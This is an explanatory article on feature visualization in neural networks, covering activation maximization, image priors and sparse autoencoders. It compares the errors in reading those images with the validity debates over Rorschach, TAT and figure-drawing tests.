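# Feature visualization: telling what a network represents from what viewers read into the image

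## What does a feature visualization show, and where can error enter?

Feature visualization is a way to study neural networks, mostly those that take images as input. A program constructs an image that makes one chosen part of the network respond very strongly, and a person looks at the image and says what that part represents. If the image is full of feathers, the part presumably has something to do with feathers.

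This inference can be wrong because the program can leave patterns in the image that are unrelated to the part under study, or because a person can recognize things in the image that play no role in the network's computation. Understanding how either error happens requires knowing what the program computes.

### Units and activations

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's by multiplying them by weights, adding them up, and applying a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. To train an image classifier, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the last layer's numbers mostly indicate the right label. Nobody decides what any number in the middle layers should stand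 for.

A unit is the part of the network a researcher is studying, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The smallest unit is a neuron, which outputs a single number. Many image networks apply the same weights at every position in the image. The neurons that share one set of weights make up a channel, so a channel for horizontal edges would respond to one anywhere in the image. A unit can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons in one layer.

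Neuroscientists were asking what individual cells respond to before these networks existed. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex. They came upon a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles. They had to try one image after another, but a researcher who has an artificial network's weights can calculate which change to the image would raise a unit's activation.

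### Constructing the image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned that calculation into a method and named it activation maximization. It runs as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise, run it through the trained network, and read off the unit's activation.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. This is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly while all the others stayed put.
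3. Change every pixel value by a small amount in proportion to its entry, upwards where the entry is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Repeat with the new image until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

The weights stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, and here the program adjusts an image to suit the weights.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. After every step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training images, so the program couldn't raise the activation just by scaling up the whole image. They started from nine different noise images per unit and were surprised to find that most runs ended on roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that a unit has one dominant preferred input. That conclusion has not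 held up well for larger networks, where, as discussed below, the runs can agree and still miss other things the unit responds to.

Later versions usually subtract a penalty. Write x for the image, a(x) for the unit's activation, and R(x) for a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The program then searches for

`x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]`

that is, the image for which activation minus penalty is largest. At step t it updates the image by

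`x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x`

where both gradients are those at x(t), and ε₁ and ε₂ set how far the program moves towards a higher activation and towards a lower penalty.

Without the penalty, the program tends to produce an image that nobody can read. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the finished image strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise. An image prior is any constraint, whether a penalty or not, that pushes the image towards looking natural or smooth. Much of the research since 2009 has gone into finding better priors. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined a few simple constraints to produce legible images for the channels of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. In *Understanding AI from the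 Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks.

Even a legible x* is an extreme input. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts human brain activity from video, and optimized an image to maximize the predicted response of a brain region that responds most strongly to faces. The image had recognizable eyes, noses and mouths, and its predicted response was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the one portrait photograph they tested. So a feature visualization shows what pushes a unit beyond its usual range, which may differ from what usually activates it. The same image may also strongly activate other units. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for a classifier's "hartebeest"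 output is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike.

Researchers now use the method on many kinds of network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares three older designs with the newer vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and exchanges information among them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapts the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method can also expose mistakes in software. When Nguyen and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the visualizations had the swapped colours too, revealing a fault that accuracy scores might never have shown.

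### Photographs beside the constructed image

The alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These top natural examples have the advantage of being real inputs, but each photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a branch, a viewer can't tell from the picture whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The collection may also lack the most informative image, and the top nine may all show only one of several kinds of input that activate the unit.

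Marking the spot where a unit is most active may not show what activates it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that in vision transformers, which mix information across the whole image, the most active patch often accompanies the cause rather than being the cause itself. One unit that seemed to respond to an open mouth was active only when the picture also contained eyes and a nose.

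A program that constructs an image adds only what raises the activation or lowers the penalty, so it can separate a cause from the things that usually appear with it. But it typically produces one extreme example, whereas a collection of photographs shows a range. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet channel for which they needed both constructed images and photographs. Its visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then had the program make several images for the same channel, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. The photographs that activated the channel most supported the idea that it responds to fur-like texture, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

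Many studies therefore show constructed images alongside natural examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed each participant a constructed image, nine top-activating photographs, and maps of where the unit was active in each photograph.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things with no evident connection. Olah and colleagues found a channel whose images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the classifier ResNet50: one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Polysemantic units are a serious problem for feature visualization because a single image may show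 only one of the things a unit responds to, or blend them all into something that matches none.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. For example, two neurons might represent three features. Fur activates only the first neuron, giving activations of (1, 0); wheels activate only the second, giving (0, 1); and grass activates both, giving (0.7, 0.7). Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to both fur and grass. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

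If features do lie along such shared directions, the remedy is to study the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. In the standard form, training minimizes

`‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁`

where h is the list of the layer's activations, the columns of D are the directions, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of h. The second penalizes the summed strength of the features and so pushes most entries of z to zero. In the example, the autoencoder could write the activations for a photograph of grass as 0.7 of fur plus 0.7 of wheels, at a cost of 1.4λ, or as 1 of grass, at a cost of λ. It favours grass. It would give the same answer, wrongly this time, for a photograph with a little fur and a little of a wheel in it.

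Activation maximization works on a sparse autoencoder feature as it does on any other unit, with the feature's strength as a(x). Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared such features with ordinary channels in the same layer of Stable Diffusion. The image for one channel jumbled eyes, noses, paws and feathers, while one feature gave a human figure from different random starts, and its top natural examples also showed human figures. However, the comparison relies on the researchers' own reading of a small sample, and it mainly shows that the images became easier to read.

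Sparse autoencoders also have their own problems. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A general feature can also fail to activate where it should because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. So although a sparse autoencoder feature is a better candidate for a unit with one meaning, it may not have one, and the network may not compute with it.

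### From unit to image to label to claim

A researcher who uses feature visualization goes from a unit to an image, then to a label (a viewer's or program's description of what the unit responds to), and then to a claim about the network. Each step can fail in a different way. A hypothetical channel 212, in the middle of a photograph classifier, has a visualization that looks like a dog's face, with brown fur, two dark round patches side by side, and a third below them.

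In the first case, channel 212 responds only to brown fur. The fur in the image therefore reflects the channel, but the dark patches come from the image prior or the optimizer. They are a method artifact, an error that enters when the image is made. Similarly, Olah and colleagues report that rewarding the program for making its images differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. A prior trained on photographs might add the whole face. Nguyen and colleagues concede that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a given detail comes from the prior, the network or both.

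Now suppose that the patches are genuine, and the channel responds to dark spots on a brown ground, in any number and any arrangement. The image contains dozens of spots, and three happen to lie like two eyes and a nose, so the viewer labels it "dog's face". Here the error enters at the label, not in the image. It is called projection, because the viewer has supplied an arrangement that makes no difference to the activation, much as people find figures in an inkblot.

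A researcher can also overgeneralize from an image and label that are both right. Suppose channel 212 does respond to dogs' faces, and the researcher concludes that it is the network's dog detector. The channel may respond just as strongly to foxes or car bodies, which one image need not show. It may stay near zero for a dog in profile, and later layers may not use it when the network assigns the label "dog". The image and its label give no evidence about how the channel responds to other inputs or what role it plays in the network.

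Errors from the method and the viewer can combine. An image prior may contribute only two vague dark patches, and the viewer fills in the rest of a face. If a different prior or optimizer removes a dog from the image while the unit stays the same, the dog was an artifact of the method. If the viewer read the dog into the image, every pixel can be faithful to the unit, and only the reading has to change for the dog to disappear.

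### Three claims that sound alike

People often mistake the claims "this image excites the unit", "people see a dog in it" and "the unit detects dogs in photographs" for a single finding. The first is about the network and one input. Anyone with access to the network can check it by running the image through and reading the unit's activation. It will nearly always be true, because the program built the image to excite the unit. Method artifacts and viewers' projection don't affect whether it is true.

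The second is a claim about people, so we can check it by asking them. Reliability is how closely repeated readings or different raters agree, and the American Educational Research Association's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) counts variation among qualified raters as error. Validity is how far the evidence supports an interpretation of a result. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) emphasizes that validity belongs to the use of a test for a particular purpose, not to the test itself. Confidence is a poor guide to either reliability or validity. Colin and colleagues compared six networks, and the one whose features people described most confidently came last when other participants had to point out where a feature occurred in a new photograph.

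The third claim is about photographs in general. It is true if the activation is high for most photographs with a dog and low for most without one, and one image is not enough to establish that.

The three differ in two cases already described. The designers of the bell pepper classifier trained its output to rise for photographs of bell peppers. Activation maximization without a prior produced an image that excites this output strongly, but people see only noise in it. People see a dog's head in the image that excites the GoogLeNet channel, but the channel responds to a texture, and a spoon can excite it too.

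## What did psychologists learn from testing inkblots and other projective tests?

Clinical psychologists have long made inferences much like labeling a network's feature from an image. They show a person an ambiguous picture, or ask for a drawing, and judge what the person is like from the response. Other psychologists have spent decades checking whether those judgments are right.

### The tests and the idea behind them

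The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach developed his inkblot test in the 1920s. An examiner hands a person ten symmetrical blots, one at a time, and asks what each looks like. The examiner can score the answers for more than 100 characteristics, such as whether the person saw human figures, used the whole blot or only part of it, or mentioned colour. By the 1990s, the most common scoring method was psychologist John Exner's Comprehensive System.

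In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), the test-taker tells stories about cards that mostly show ambiguous social scenes. On one card, a young woman grips the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away. In the Draw-a-Person test, a figure-drawing test, the test-taker draws a person on a blank sheet, and the clinician looks for signs such as a large head or odd eyes.

Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, trace most projective tests to the projective hypothesis. It holds that people reveal aspects of their personality when they make sense of something ambiguous, so an interpreter can infer those aspects from their responses. Supporters hoped to learn things that people could not or would not report on a questionnaire. Few psychologists doubt that needs and experiences influence how people interpret ambiguous things, but it is much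 less clear that a particular response indicates a particular trait.

In this literature, projection is what the test taker does, but with network images it is an error by the viewer, whose position is closer to the clinician's than to the test taker's.

### Illusory correlation

Loren and Jean Chapman of the University of Wisconsin suspected that clinicians might project too, by putting their own preconceptions into their descriptions of patients. In *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982), they suggest that the Rorschach and Draw-a-Person may therefore be "projective tests in more ways than one".

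*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the experiments behind this suggestion. In 1967 the Chapmans asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. They largely agreed, with 91% linking odd eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linking a large or emphasized head to intelligence. Many earlier studies had looked for these relations and not found them.

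The Chapmans then gave students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or that he worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had connected with drawings, but the Chapmans assigned them at random, so that no symptom went with any feature. After looking through the set, the students reported which features and symptoms had occurred together. Like the clinicians, they connected odd eyes with suspicion and broad shoulders with concerns about manliness.

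In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with the Rorschach and supposed signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry still classified as a disorder. Most clinicians said the signs were responses that mentioned the anus, genitals, feminine clothing or figures of uncertain sex. Students saw Rorschach responses alongside personality statements and named the same signs, although the correlation between those signs and homosexuality was again zero in the material they saw.

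The Chapmans called this illusory correlation, in which people report a relation between two kinds of event when there is none, or when it is weaker than they report or the opposite of it. Their experiments show that a person can form the same beliefs as the clinicians without any supporting cases, because eyes bring watchfulness to mind and heads bring intelligence. The experiments don't directly show how the clinicians formed their beliefs, but since the signs had already failed in studies of real patients, these associations are the most plausible explanation.

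The effect can survive strong evidence to the contrary. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (2000), King and Koehler asked people who knew nothing about handwriting analysis to study 40 handwriting samples, each paired with an invented personality profile. When the pairing was random, participants saw relations that handwriting analysts claim to exist, such as a link between large writing and egotism. In a second experiment, the researchers built in correlations of .98. For some participants, these contradicted the analysts' claims, so that large writing belonged to modest people. Participants' judgments were still biased towards the analysts' claims after King and Koehler accounted for the actual correlations. The researchers attributed the bias to associations between the words describing the handwriting and the words for the traits.

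Seeing more patients doesn't necessarily help, as a made-up example of 100 patients shows:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Odd eyes in the drawing | 30 | 20 |
| Ordinary eyes in the drawing | 30 | 20 |

In both rows 60% of the patients are suspicious, so odd eyes in a drawing don't help predict who is suspicious. But a clinician will have met 30 suspicious patients who drew odd eyes, and could easily remember them as 30 confirmations. Watts and colleagues explain that people rely too heavily on cases where both things occurred and have trouble remembering cases where something did not happen. Seeing ten times as many patients in the same proportions would give the clinician 300 apparent confirmations, but still no evidence that odd eyes are linked to suspiciousness.

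Training can even make illusory correlation worse. In 1976 Dowling and Graham ran a test with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire scored on several scales. They paired the names of ten scales with ten statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible", so that no statement went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates still reported a relation for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported one for nine. A course gives less experience than years of practice, but the practising clinicians in the Chapmans' studies also named signs that research had contradicted.

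### Which scores held up

None of this shows that every sign is worthless. Lilienfeld and colleagues examined individual scores, or indexes, rather than judging projective tests in general, because validity depends on the purpose. Some features of figure drawings, for example, may be related to artistic ability or intelligence but have little or no relation to mental illness. They counted an index as supported only if several rigorous studies by independent researchers had found that it was consistently related to a specific symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait.

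A few indexes met the standard. The better-supported Rorschach indexes concerned disordered thinking, schizophrenia, the likely outcome of treatment, and dependency on others. Most Rorschach and TAT indexes did not meet the standard, and the evidence for figure drawings was weaker still. Scorers agreed perfectly on one TAT index of how far people think ahead, but it had almost no correlation with any of the personality measures the researchers tried.

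Lilienfeld and colleagues also noticed that some interpretations could not be proved wrong. If a meek person told violent TAT stories, a clinician could say that the meekness was a defence against underlying aggression. If an aggressive person told the same stories, the clinician could take them as confirming the aggression.

Selective publication made the evidence for projective tests look stronger than it was. Lilienfeld and colleagues compared published and unpublished studies on detecting child sexual abuse and found markedly larger effects in the published ones. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the average effect across published studies tends to be too high.

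*The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013), the largest review of individual Rorschach scores, is more favourable. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues combined published studies of the 65 main variables in the Comprehensive System. They found a mean correlation of r = .27 with external criteria, such as psychiatric diagnoses and observers' ratings, and of .08 with what people reported about themselves. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, about 7% and under 1% respectively. Thirteen variables had excellent support, 17 good and 10 modest, while 13 had little or none, and nobody had done a relevant study of the remaining 12. The best-supported variables were mostly measures of thinking and perception.

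The .08 correlation with self-reports would be expected if the Rorschach captures things that people don't know about themselves, but also if it captures nothing. We have to use the external criteria to tell which is true.

Wood, Garb and colleagues, longstanding critics of the test, accepted part of this result. In *A Second Look at the Validity of Widely Used Rorschach Indices* (2015), they agreed that four groups of cognitive scores are valid: those measuring how many images a person reports, how complex the images are, how well they fit the shape of the blot, and how odd the person's speech and reasoning are. One of the critics had called in 1999 for a moratorium on using the Rorschach in clinics and courts, and the group now withdrew that call for these scores.

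They disputed the rest, and re-analysed the four non-cognitive scores with the highest reported validity, adding unpublished dissertations. The estimate for Sum of Shading, which supposedly measures distress, fell from .37 to .09, and the estimate for the Anatomy and X-ray score, which supposedly measures worry about one's body, fell from .33 to .07. The Suicide Constellation kept a high average, but that average came from only three studies. One found no relation, and another had used the same patients to construct the score and to test it.

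The Rorschach score Weighted Sum of Color is supposed to show how far emotions influence a person's thoughts. It had an average validity of .41, and people with mania scored high. But patients with borderline personality disorder, which is known for unstable emotions, scored close to normal. In one dissertation, people's ratings of themselves on this quality correlated .48 with ratings by friends and relatives, but neither set of ratings correlated with the Rorschach score. The score seems to measure something, but probably not what its interpreters say it does.

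Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, rejected the re-analysis. They reported that it contained numerous errors and left out studies, and objected that the critics had not checked whether a second person would code the studies the same way. They also argued that many of the dissertations were poor, and said their own tests had found no publication bias. The critics had already responded to the concern about quality: well-known Rorschach researchers had supervised many of the dissertations, and the one systematic comparison had found them no worse than published studies.

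The critics' figures suggest that dissertations explain only part of the drop for Sum of Shading. Their estimate from the published studies fell from .41 to .22 when they replaced some of the original comparison groups, before they added any new studies. The result therefore depends considerably on a choice of comparison groups that the two sides could reasonably dispute. For Anatomy and X-ray, most of the drop comes from the new studies, nearly all of which are dissertations.

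In an official statement, the Society for Personality Assessment (2005) defended the Rorschach with data comparing its validity to that of the MMPI and intelligence tests. The critics agree that the average difference between the Rorschach and the MMPI is probably not large, so anyone who dismisses the Rorschach for its modest correlations should also be uneasy about some respected questionnaires.

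### What a test adds, and how often a sign is wrong

Even a valid score can be useless if it adds nothing to what the clinician already knows. A test's incremental validity is how much it improves accuracy when added to other evidence. This matters for the Rorschach because the test takes two to three hours to administer, score and interpret.

In one study that Lilienfeld and colleagues describe, psychologists used test results to judge whether people were psychiatric patients or nurses of similar age and education. They were right 57% of the time with the TAT alone, 88% with the MMPI alone, and 80% with both. Adding the TAT to the MMPI therefore made them less accurate, which shows that judges who give weight to a poor source can do worse than those who never see it. Adding Rorschach results to other information likewise almost never improved psychologists' judgments.

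Some scores did improve predictions, mostly when a formula rather than a clinician combined them. The Rorschach index of thought disorder improved predictions of later psychotic symptoms beyond what an interview gave, and the index of treatment prospects added to what intelligence and MMPI scores could predict. In *On the Science of Rorschach Research* (2000), Meyer complained that critics had described his data as evidence against incremental validity when the data supported it. For nearly all Rorschach scores, however, Lilienfeld and colleagues found no evidence that they add anything.

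A sign is also weaker evidence of a condition when the condition is rare. Researchers often test a sign on two groups of about equal size, one with the condition and one without. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of people with the condition and 10% of people without it. With 100 people in each group, 90 show the sign, and 80 of those 90 (89%) have the condition.

Now suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 people, of whom 2% have the condition. Of the 20 who have it, 16 show the sign. Of the 980 who don't, 98 show it. So only 16 of the 114 people with the sign have the condition, or 14%. The sign is exactly as good as before, but there are now far more healthy people who can show it by chance. In general,

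`P(condition | sign) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)`

where p is the proportion of people who have the condition (the base rate), s is how often the sign appears in people who have it, and f is how often it appears in people who don't.

The false-positive rate, f, is easy to underestimate. In a study of 123 non-patient adults in California, about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Rorschach's Schizophrenia Index. Research supports using this index to separate psychotic from non-psychotic patients. But schizophrenia affects only around one person in a hundred, so even if the index caught every case, most of the people it flagged in the general population would not have the illness.

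### What carries over to images of network units

Researchers should validate each kind of visual sign separately. People might be very good at recognizing that a unit responds to stripes or fur, but poor at recognizing that it responds to faces or whole scenes. An average over all units would hide this difference, much as the average of r = .27 for Rorschach scores combines well-supported scores with unsupported ones. Success with edge-detecting channels in an early layer also wouldn't justify a label such as "dog's face" in a later one.

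The base-rate calculation applies to labels too. Suppose that 20 of a layer's 1,000 channels respond specifically to faces, and that a face-like image appears for 80% of those channels and 10% of the others, perhaps because two dark blobs are enough to suggest eyes. Then only 16 of the 114 channels with face-like images are face channels. In an experiment with 20 face channels and 20 others, the same sign would look far more reliable, because 16 of the 18 channels with face-like images would be face channels. To find f, researchers need to know how often viewers see faces in images made for units that do not respond to faces.

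They also need a criterion that doesn't depend on the image or its viewers, and the unit's activation on new photographs is an obvious candidate. A second visualization made with the same image prior isn't independent, because it can repeat the same method artifact. Agreement between viewers may only show that they share an association, as the clinicians did with eyes and suspicion. Even a label that predicts activation fairly well can be wrong. "Dog" could do so for a channel that responds to fur, because most dogs have fur. Weighted Sum of Color has roughly the same problem.

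Top natural examples encourage illusory correlation because they come only from the top row of the four-cell table, the inputs that strongly activate the unit. If seven of the nine show dogs, the viewer has seven confirmations but doesn't know how many dog photographs leave the unit inactive. Someone who has just seen a dog in the constructed image will probably also find the dogs in the photographs more convincing. A fair test has to include photographs with and without dogs, chosen regardless of how strongly they activate the unit.

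The viewer should also commit to a label before the test. If "dog detector" becomes "dog detector in certain contexts" whenever a dog fails to activate the unit, no photograph can count against the label, just as no behaviour could count against some readings of the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT). A paper that shows only its most legible units misleads readers in the same way as a journal that prints only positive results, even if each image is genuine.

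Finally, researchers should ask what a feature visualization adds to evidence that is easier to get, such as a unit's top photographs, which can be found without optimization or an image prior. They should compare viewers who see only the photographs with viewers who see both the photographs and the constructed image. If everyone sees both, researchers can't tell which one led to a correct answer. Given the TAT result, they should also consider that adding the image might make viewers less accurate.

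### Where the analogy fails

An inkblot test studies the person looking at the inkblot, and the projective hypothesis treats differences in what people see as information about them. Feature visualization studies the network, so if ten people see ten different things in a channel's image, most of them are probably wrong about the channel. The poor record of many Rorschach scores is therefore not direct evidence against feature visualization, because those scores failed as measures of the viewer, which feature visualization does not try to measure.

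Figure drawing is a closer parallel, because the patient produces the picture and somebody else interprets it. But it was always an open question whether the eyes in a drawing had anything to do with the patient's suspicions, whereas a feature visualization has a known connection to its unit, because the program constructed the image by raising that unit's activation. The Chapmans found that well-trained interpreters can confidently agree on a relation that does not exist, and this finding applies to feature visualization too.

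Networks are also far easier to test than people. When TAT scores changed between sessions, researchers could not tell whether the test was unreliable or people felt obliged to invent new stories the second time. One team found more stable scores when it asked people to repeat their earlier stories, and another found the reverse. Earlier images don't affect an image classifier with fixed weights, so it gives the same activation for the same input every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. A researcher can run it on a million photographs, or on one photograph a thousand times with a different detail removed each time.

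Researchers can also check their interpretations of feature visualizations against a better criterion than psychologists had for projective tests. A low correlation between a test and a psychiatric diagnosis may partly reflect errors in the diagnosis, whereas a program can read a unit's activation exactly. People still have to decide which photographs show a dog, and a high activation doesn't establish that later layers use the unit to recognize one. But researchers can test that by changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect on the network's output, while psychologists can't directly change a patient's suspicions to measure their effects.

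## How much of the image comes from the method rather than the network?

Part of every readable feature visualization comes from the image prior, and a viewer can't tell from the image alone how large that part is. Researchers can get a rough idea by removing or replacing the prior and seeing what changes.

### What appears without a prior

Without a prior, the program usually produces noise like the "bell pepper" image described earlier. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) reports that adjusting the step size doesn't help. If the program runs long enough, some of what the unit detects appears, but the noise still dominates.

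Noise can excite a unit because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and changing any of them changes the activation by 0.001 times as much. If the program shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by about 1.5, although a person would hardly notice the change. Drawing an eye that alters 1,000 values by 0.15 each would raise it by only 0.15. In a real network the rates differ between pixels and change as the image changes, but many tiny changes can still raise the activation more than a single visible object does.

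The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many layers shrink their input by skipping positions or summarizing small blocks, so some pixels affect the activation more than their neighbours. Olah and colleagues found that these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

### Simple priors

One common remedy is to penalize total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses noise, but it also suppresses sharp edges and fine textures, which may be exactly what the unit responds to. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. This discourages noise that activates the unit only at exact pixel positions, along with any real feature that depends on an exact position or angle. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses both remedies to visualize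 sparse autoencoder features.

Every such penalty is an assumption about which images are likely. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximizing the activation a(x) minus the penalty λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) is a hidden prior that favours some images regardless of how the network responds to them.

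Simple priors often fail on large recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in the images' frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, striped patterns with different spacings and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands lie). Images optimized for a vision transformer had far more energy in the finest waves than photographs do, but images optimized for older networks such as VGG did not.

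Their method, MACO, fixes each magnitude at its average over a set of natural photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

`x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))`

Here r lists the fixed magnitudes, φ lists the phases, and F⁻¹ (the inverse Fourier transform) adds up the waves to form an image. MACO optimizes the phases because people recognize objects mainly from phase. It needs no penalty term and only two random alterations of the image, cropping and added noise. The earlier method used about a dozen alterations.

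MACO imposes a photograph's usual mix of coarse and fine detail, though it can't produce a dog's head by itself. Regular stripes across a whole image would concentrate nearly all the energy in a few frequencies, so MACO can't produce them even for a unit that responds to exactly such stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images, for example to reveal a spurious feature.

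Making the images more natural also lowered the activation. For one vision transformer, the average class output was 5.05 with cropping and noise, 8.18 without cropping, and 11.7 without either. Without these steps, the images were also further from real photographs on both distance measures. The most legible image is therefore often not the one that activates the unit most.

### Image generators

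An image generator is a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The program searches for the code whose picture activates the unit most, instead of changing the pixels directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe one version with a code of 4,096 numbers and a generator trained on ImageNet. Its pictures have natural colours and whole objects, whereas pictures made with simpler priors often have pieces of bell pepper scattered across them.

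This improvement is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the scattered pieces. The classifier may have learned only the shiny green skin and not the shape of a pepper. Or, because the program changes pixels separately, adding another patch of skin may be easier than arranging a whole pepper. Producing a whole pepper with a generator doesn't show which explanation is right, because the generator was trained on photographs of whole objects and may have supplied the shape.

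An object missing from a generated image can reveal a fault in the network. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to find images that would make a captioning network report a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches and trees with no birds. They then digitally removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network still reported one, which confirmed the fault without using the generator.

Some newer methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt so that the picture the diffusion model Stable Diffusion makes from it activates the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that this restricts the pictures to what a prompt can express, and that many features are too fine-grained for words.

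They also generated images for one sparse autoencoder feature with a second goal, matching a fixed text prompt. CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, scored the match. As they strengthened this goal, the match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation therefore doesn't show that the objects in a picture have anything to do with the feature.

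Researchers who use brain activity to reconstruct what people see have the same problem. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) warns that diffusion models can produce many different pictures from the same brain data, so researchers may show only the most appealing ones. It also warns against mistaking realistic pictures for accurate ones.

### Changing the seed, the prior and the unit

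The easiest check is to change the seed, the number that determines the random starting image. If the same pattern appears from many seeds, it doesn't depend on one particular starting image. But it may still come from the prior, which is the same in every run.

Take the hypothetical channel 212 again, and suppose that it responds only to brown fur. The table gives invented penalties for two priors, one learned from photographs and one that rewards smoothness:

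| | Activation | Penalty from photographs | Activation minus penalty | Smoothness penalty | Activation minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur with eyes | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Fur alone | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

With the prior from photographs, fur with eyes scores best, so a hundred seeds could all produce eyes even though the channel does not respond to them. With the smoothness prior, the eyes disappear. Researchers should therefore change the prior as well as the seed, preferably to a very different kind, because two generators trained on the same photographs might both put eyes on fur.

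Details that survive under very different priors probably come from the network, but keeping only those details can discard real ones. For example, if a channel responds to fine parallel lines, a smoothness penalty may erase them. A more direct test is to paint out a detail and measure whether the activation falls.

Another check is the reward for differences between images that exposed the fur channel in GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues compute, for each image, how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

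`G(i,j) = Σ over positions of [ activation of channel i × activation of channel j ]`

The program tries to make these tables of numbers differ between images while keeping the unit's activation high. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving the same object to another corner barely changes the table. For one GoogLeNet unit, this method produced several kinds of ball, where ordinary optimization had produced a single image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how different the images should be, or how to measure the difference. Rewarding difference can also introduce unrelated details, so it is safer to base a label on what all the images share.

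One check is to keep the seed and change the unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski noticed a house-like shape in a picture for one channel of Stable Diffusion, then found the same shape in pictures made with the same seed for unrelated channels. The shape therefore had nothing to do with the channel.

### Features of a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski's work also shows how much the image can depend on where the program starts. A feature of a diffusion model can be active at several stages of noise removal. For each feature, they chose up to three stages at which it was most often among the twenty most active features, called these its activity peaks, and made separate images for each peak.

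In one study, starting the search from random noise produced only noise for every channel and sparse autoencoder feature tested. The search therefore started from a picture that Stable Diffusion generated with the feature artificially amplified, a technique called steering. This picture acts as a prior because it starts the search near an image that already looks plausible.

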